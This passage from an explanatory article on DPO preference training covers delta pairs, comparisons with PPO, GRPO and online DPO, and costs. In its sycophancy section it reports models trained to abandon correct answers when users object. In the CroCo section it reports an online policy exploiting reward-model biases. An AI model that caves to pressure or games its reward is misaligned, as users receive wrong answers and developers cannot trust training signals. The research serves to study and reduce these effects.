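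The responses did carry strong surface clues. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, but the two models formatted their responses differently. On maths problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features distinguished the two models well in one OLMo pair, and perfectly in another pair that Curci and colleagues picked as an extreme case.

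They also found that models learned to rank the single-author pairs correctly much more often than the mixed ones, but didn't do better on benchmarks. They interpret this as a sign that the models exploited surface clues, which is plausible but unproven. A pair such as Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B may also be easier to rank because the difference in quality is larger and the labels are more reliable.

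The original data had both more models writing responses and a judge, so this comparison can't separate their effects. To test the effect of more writers alone, Curci and colleagues built a version with nine models and no judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always preferred the response from the higher tier. The gain rose from 0.6 points with the average single pair to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B, and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B. Qwen1.5 4B improved slightly and Mistral 7B did not. More writers therefore helped three of the four trained models, but all four did better still with the judged data.

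These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who used a single pair to match judged data when training two different models. Curci and colleagues did not try Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the best pair in the earlier work. They also trained different models, most of them smaller. A developer who wants to use delta pairs should probably compare several on a small run first, and mix them with judged pairs, as the Olmo team did.

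### Sycophancy from neutral data

A preference dataset can also pass on traits that its responses never visibly display. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer:

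| Training after SFT | Gave in |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full Olmo 3 data | 31.6% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on delta pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on delta pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

The data contain almost nothing that resembles this behaviour and, taken at face value, discourage sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn, and only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, none of which show sycophancy. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses agreed with an opinion of the user's, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two responses accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

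Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the two models that wrote the responses. In the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. As in the formula from Pan and colleagues, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. A model that learns to write more like the first and less like the second may also pick up their other differences, including how they respond to a challenge. The trained model ended up far more sycophantic than either of them, just as the earlier model wrote far more headings than any answer it was trained on.

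They repeated the training with 15 pairs of response-writing models from three families. The log of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Preferring its responses raised the trained model's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%, so size alone doesn't explain the effect. One exception to the pattern is Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, which were about equally sycophantic, yet preferring the 3B model's responses still raised the rate to 21.9%.

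Six other preference losses, including IPO, ORPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so changing the loss is unlikely to solve the problem.

The increase also depends on how the user objects. DPO made the model give in more often to vague objections. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, and the rate afterwards was 96.7%.

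### Why filtering failed, and what may work

Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove the pairs responsible for sycophancy. One method they used compares the change in the model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair. Xiao and Aranguri, who developed the method, had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by dropping 30,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues dropped 60,000 pairs without reducing sycophancy.

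A second method, logit-linear selection, comes from work by Aden-Ali and colleagues on hidden effects in preference data. It gives a model a system prompt that describes a trait, then measures how much the prompt raises the log-probability of each response:

```
Δ(x,y) = log π(y | x, system prompt) − log π(y | x)
weight = [ Δ(x,y_w) − Δ(x,y_l) ] / (|y_w| + |y_l|)
```

Training on the highest-weighted pairs can make a model behave as if it had received the prompt, even if the pairs look ordinary. This worked for sycophancy on an older, general preference dataset. On Olmo's delta pairs, training on the 25,000 highest-weighted pairs had little or no more effect than training on 25,000 random ones.

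The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so removing a few thousand suspicious pairs can't help much. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 delta pairs produced rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 33.0%, respectively.

To limit sycophancy, Blank and colleagues recommend pairing models that are similarly sycophantic, which in practice means having a judge select responses from a large pool of models. Tülu 3's original judged data supports this, since DPO on it lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. But training on Olmo's judged pairs still increased sycophancy. A large pool helps only partly because the stronger models in it tend to write the chosen responses, and they are often more sycophantic.

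Testing both models for unwanted traits before they write any responses takes little compute, and the ratio of the rates at which they show a trait gives an early warning. This only works for traits that somebody thinks to test, and Blank and colleagues tested just one, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Training a character on purpose

Developers can use the same mechanism deliberately. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues start from a written description of a character, such as a humorous or caring assistant. A teacher model follows the description when it writes the chosen responses, and the model in training writes the rejected ones without the description. DPO then teaches the model to show the character without the description. Further training on the model's own reflections about its character reinforces that behaviour.

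If the teacher is a different model, the pairs contrast the two models as well as the two characters, so DPO may also pass on some of the teacher's other habits. Having the same model write both responses, one with the description and one without, would remove most of that difference.

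## DPO compared with reinforcement learning

Standard DPO trains on responses written before training begins, whichever models wrote them. Reinforcement learning samples new responses from the current policy, scores them and updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose that halfway through training, the policy starts to open every answer with an apology. Reinforcement learning will sample those apologies, and a reward model can give them low scores. DPO can discourage them only if the dataset already contains pairs in which the rejected response apologises.

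According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the main weakness of offline preference training is that it mostly changes how often a model does things it can already do, and learns only from comparisons already collected.

### A response that appears in no pair

A response missing from the pairs can gain probability without raising the DPO loss, as response C did in the toy case from the derivation. A second example adds the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two ordinary responses, A and B, a probability of 0.495 each, and a bad response, C, a probability of 0.01. The data say only that people prefer A to B. Here are two policies that training might produce, with β = 0.1:

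| | A | B | C | DPO loss | β × KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.585 | 0.04 |
| Policy 2 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.585 | 0.39 |

Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, but the KL penalty in the last column is ten times as large for policy 2.

Reinforcement learning would apply that penalty and also score C, but the score only helps if it is roughly right. By the formula for the optimal policy, C becomes as likely as A when its score is higher than A's by β log(0.495/0.01), which is 0.39 for β = 0.1. A reward model trained on the same data would have no examples of C either, and it could overrate C by more than 0.39.

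Xu, Fu and colleagues prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that any policy PPO can reach from a dataset also minimises the DPO loss, and that DPO has other solutions that PPO can't reach. The second claim depends on a response whose probability under the reference model is exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never produces. If every response has a nonzero reference probability, each DPO solution is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well, so the practical question is which solution training tends to find.

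In an experiment with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept them unlikely.

### Better-tuned PPO

PPO lost to DPO in the 2023 experiments, possibly because of poor tuning. Xu and colleagues tested how much tuning matters on APPS, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. They started from Code Llama 34B after SFT and made three changes to a basic version of PPO. The figures show how many introductory problems the model solved when it could write five programs for each:

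| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly moving reference model as well | 44.4% |

An advantage is the amount by which a result exceeds the value function's estimate, and normalising puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. The moving reference model gradually follows the policy, so the KL penalty doesn't hold the policy to its starting point. Depending on these details, PPO was 21 points worse than SFT or six points better. A DPO win over a basic PPO is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare at their best.

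Xu and colleagues compared the improved PPO with DPO and iterated DPO on dialogue, safety and code. In iterated DPO, the model writes new responses, a reward model or a program labels them, and DPO runs again on the new pairs.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses on SafeRLHF | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
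| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, harder programming problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first two rows used Llama 2 7B and the others used Code Llama 34B. On dialogue, iterating DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared answers directly, it preferred PPO to ordinary DPO by 42% to 30%, and to iterated DPO by 36% to 28%. The rest were ties.

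Making DPO safer required changes to the training data. DPO from a general SFT model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. This rose to 71.8% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the same dataset, and to 80.8% when they also dropped pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful. Iterated DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful, with a helpfulness score of −2.96 against PPO's +1.69.

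The zero on CodeContests is better evidence of how badly DPO can fail than of how well it can do. The model could solve 15% of the problems before DPO, and afterwards it wrote meaningless fragments of code. The pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, not from the model, and the squeezing effect is strongest when DPO pushes down responses that the model would rarely write. The APPS result is harder to attribute to poor training pairs, because the model wrote most of them itself and the tests labelled them almost perfectly. Iterated DPO still fell below SFT at all three model sizes. PPO also fell slightly below SFT with the 7-billion-parameter model, so its advantage over SFT on code appeared only with larger models.

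### The same data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both methods on five preference datasets. PPO's reward model saw the same pairs as DPO, and PPO generated its responses to the same prompts. The figures are averages over six categories of benchmark:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
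|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, votes from users | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange, votes on forum answers | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar, synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The model scored 56.8 before preference tuning. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, but the choice of dataset made a far larger difference. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback gave a higher score than training with PPO on any of the other four.

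PPO's gains were also uneven. It beat DPO on code with all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose voters often preferred toxic answers. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness with four of the five datasets.

Developers can also make a separate reward model larger than the policy and apply it to prompts that have no labelled responses. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of a five-point gain on GSM8K. When the PPO prompts also included GSM8K's training questions, the GSM8K score reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference tuning. Using those questions with DPO would first require generating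 and labelling pairs of responses to them. But adding more maths and coding prompts to the general mix didn't improve the overall average.

### Drawing fresh pairs during training

Both of these studies compare two things at once, because PPO has a different loss from DPO and also uses fresher data. It's possible to separate them, since the DPO loss works on any pair, including one the model wrote a moment ago. The training loop is then:

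1. Copy the current policy to a generator.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the generator.
3. Score them with a reward model or a program, and form pairs.
4. Make s updates with the DPO loss, then return to step 1.

With s = 1, this is online DPO. If the generator never changes, it is offline DPO, and anything in between is semi-online. Iterated DPO is semi-online with infrequent generator updates, since each round is a whole pass through the data.

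In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied s while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that many developers use to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average score in place of a value function. If three of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375.

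They trained separate models for maths, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them. MATH-500 is a set of maths problems, and the other two tests use an LLM judge:

| Training | Updates per refresh (s) | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
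| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained six points on MATH-500, while every method with fresh data gained about ten. The offline run used responses from the starting model, so its pairs were on-policy when training began. They became less so as the model changed, which seems to have limited its gain.

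Refreshing every 100 updates (s = 100) was enough for maths, but chat training was unstable at that interval and needed more frequent refreshes. With s = 5, semi-online DPO closed 85% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 95% on Arena-Hard. GRPO beat online DPO on one chat test and lost on the other, so neither loss was clearly better.

### Why online DPO resembles GRPO

The gradients help to explain why the two did about equally well. Take a group of two responses, one right and one wrong. Their average score is 0.5, so GRPO gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, and with fresh samples and no KL term it moves the parameters in the direction

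```
GRPO:  0.5 · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

DPO's gradient weight is 0.5 when the policy equals the reference model, so its direction is

```
DPO:   β · 0.5 · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

The two differ only by the constant β. Later in training, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well relative to the reference, but GRPO does not. GRPO also learns from the whole group, whereas DPO uses only one pair. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every right answer with every wrong one, and adding the two losses together, but neither made much difference.

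Online DPO therefore has much more in common with reinforcement learning than with DPO on a fixed dataset. It also shares some of reinforcement learning's problems. The variety of the model's output fell sharply during online maths training with either loss. If the reference model stayed fixed, responses could suddenly become very short and less accurate. Some DPO runs also diverged without warning. Increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are close to zero, reduced this problem.

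Online DPO on chat prompts alone improved chat performance but lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a loss that the chat tests don't measure. When the model was trained on maths first and chat second, its MATH-500 score still ended at 33.3. Training on chat first and maths second gave 54.7 on MATH-500 and 62.3 on Arena-Hard, better than the original model on both. Mixing the two from the start gave 57.3 on MATH-500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard.

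### When fresh data does not help

How much fresh responses help depends on how accurate their scores are. *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages on their own responses, found that offline DPO did better than online DPO, the opposite of the usual result. Offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 from it and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy repeatedly finding new ways to exploit the reward model's biases. Offline DPO uses the reward model only once, on responses from the original model, so training can't reward new responses that exploit its errors. A reward model may therefore be good enough to label a dataset but not to supervise a long online run.

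Li found that the advantage of reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the model and on the test. His DPO runs used fixed pairs and his GRPO runs sampled as they went:

| | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | 26.6 |

GRPO did no better than DPO at half a billion parameters, and Li suggests that a model has to produce enough right answers on its own before sampling helps. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored nine points higher than DPO on the kind of problem used in training, but the lead disappeared on harder problems. Li didn't run GRPO on larger models.

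Two other versions of GRPO show that reinforcement learning can fail as badly as DPO did on CodeContests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 39.6% on GSM8K when trained with one of them, well below its score with DPO. With the other, it scored 5.2%, down from 31.2% before any training.

Li notes a tension between his nine-point gap and earlier work that showed GRPO and DPO to be equivalent in theory. The two results need not conflict, because the gradients above are similar only when DPO trains on fresh samples.

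*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* asks why online training should help, since the preference pairs already contain all the human information and sampling from the model can't add any. Its experiments best support the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from the pairs, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well by that rule. If this is right, online training should help least on tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing one.

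### Cost and ease of repetition

DPO's clearest advantage is that it takes less time to rerun than PPO. Ivison and colleagues spent ten hours training a reward model, then three days running PPO on about 61,000 prompts with 256 of Google's TPU chips. DPO took nine hours on a machine with either 128 or 256 chips. In the time it took to train the reward model and run PPO once, a team could have tried about nine versions of the DPO data.

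Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by generating responses in larger batches, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. They list scores of 61.7 and 62.2 for PPO with what they describe as the same setup, so a difference of half a point may mean very little.

Li's figures support this. At half a billion parameters, GRPO cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods. At 1.5 billion, it took about six times as long as SFT. Online DPO loses much of this advantage because, like GRPO, it has to generate text throughout training. Semi-online DPO keeps some of it, since the generator can produce responses to all the prompts for the next s updates in parallel while training continues.

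Repeating a run on fixed data also makes it easier to find out what caused a change in performance. If a developer removes 10,000 pairs and the model improves, the removed pairs are the likely reason, apart from random variation. In an online run, the same change alters the policy and therefore the responses it samples next, so the cause is harder to isolate. Lambert values DPO largely because it lets people test changes to the data quickly. He recommends synthetic preference data and DPO as the starting point for most people.

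Sampling is especially expensive for agents, which may take many steps and call outside tools to finish a task. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent offline for this reason. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and an LLM judge scores the attempts for logic, accuracy and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs per task, and about 21,000 in all.

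Small teams may also find DPO easier to get working. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which specialised a Llama model in statistics, tried GRPO first, ran into several problems and switched to DPO. This is one team's experience, not a controlled test, but it fits with how much PPO's results depended on its settings.

### DPO in released models

DPO was part of the training of several large open models in 2024, including Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron 4, which has 340 billion parameters. Since then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, has become the main way to train reasoning. DPO now usually appears as one stage among several. Lambert describes its use in four recent families of open models:

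| Model | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, from Hugging Face | July 2025 | After SFT, on responses that include written reasoning |
| Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | The same, followed by RLVR |
| LFM2, from Liquid AI | November 2025 | Length-normalised, on semi-online data, followed by RLVR |
| Nemotron 3, from NVIDIA | December 2025 | Combined with a related classification loss in one offline stage |

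The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 teams independently chose the same two Qwen3 models to write their preference pairs. For Nemotron 3, a reward model that writes out its judgements scored the data.

Running DPO before RLVR can reduce the number of wasted samples. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt if every sampled answer is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of containing a correct one. If DPO first raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 34%. RLVR can then train the model to give better answers than any in the DPO data, but only where a program can check the result, so training for tone, clarity and helpfulness still requires preferences of some kind.

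As of 2026, Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works especially well in recipes like Olmo's, where the model has learned from many different teachers, and may help less in cleaner recipes. He adds that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He offers these as hypotheses. He also expects the gap between DPO and these methods to last, because companies can reuse the systems they build to train reasoning models for preference training.

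The comparisons with well-tuned PPO support his view of DPO with a fixed dataset, though PPO's lead of 0.7 points is small, and better data could easily outweigh it. The best evidence against a stronger version of his view is that online DPO did as well as GRPO in experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. That suggests DPO's lower ceiling comes mostly from stale data and not from its loss. But those experiments used a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the largest policy in any of these comparisons had 34 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them what works best for the most capable models.

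The companies that train those models could probably answer the question, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their current training methods. Outsiders can't tell how much these companies use DPO, on what data, or whether they tested it against reinforcement learning and dropped it. DPO may be prominent in open models partly because smaller teams can afford it, and its absence from public accounts of closed models isn't evidence that their developers don't use it.
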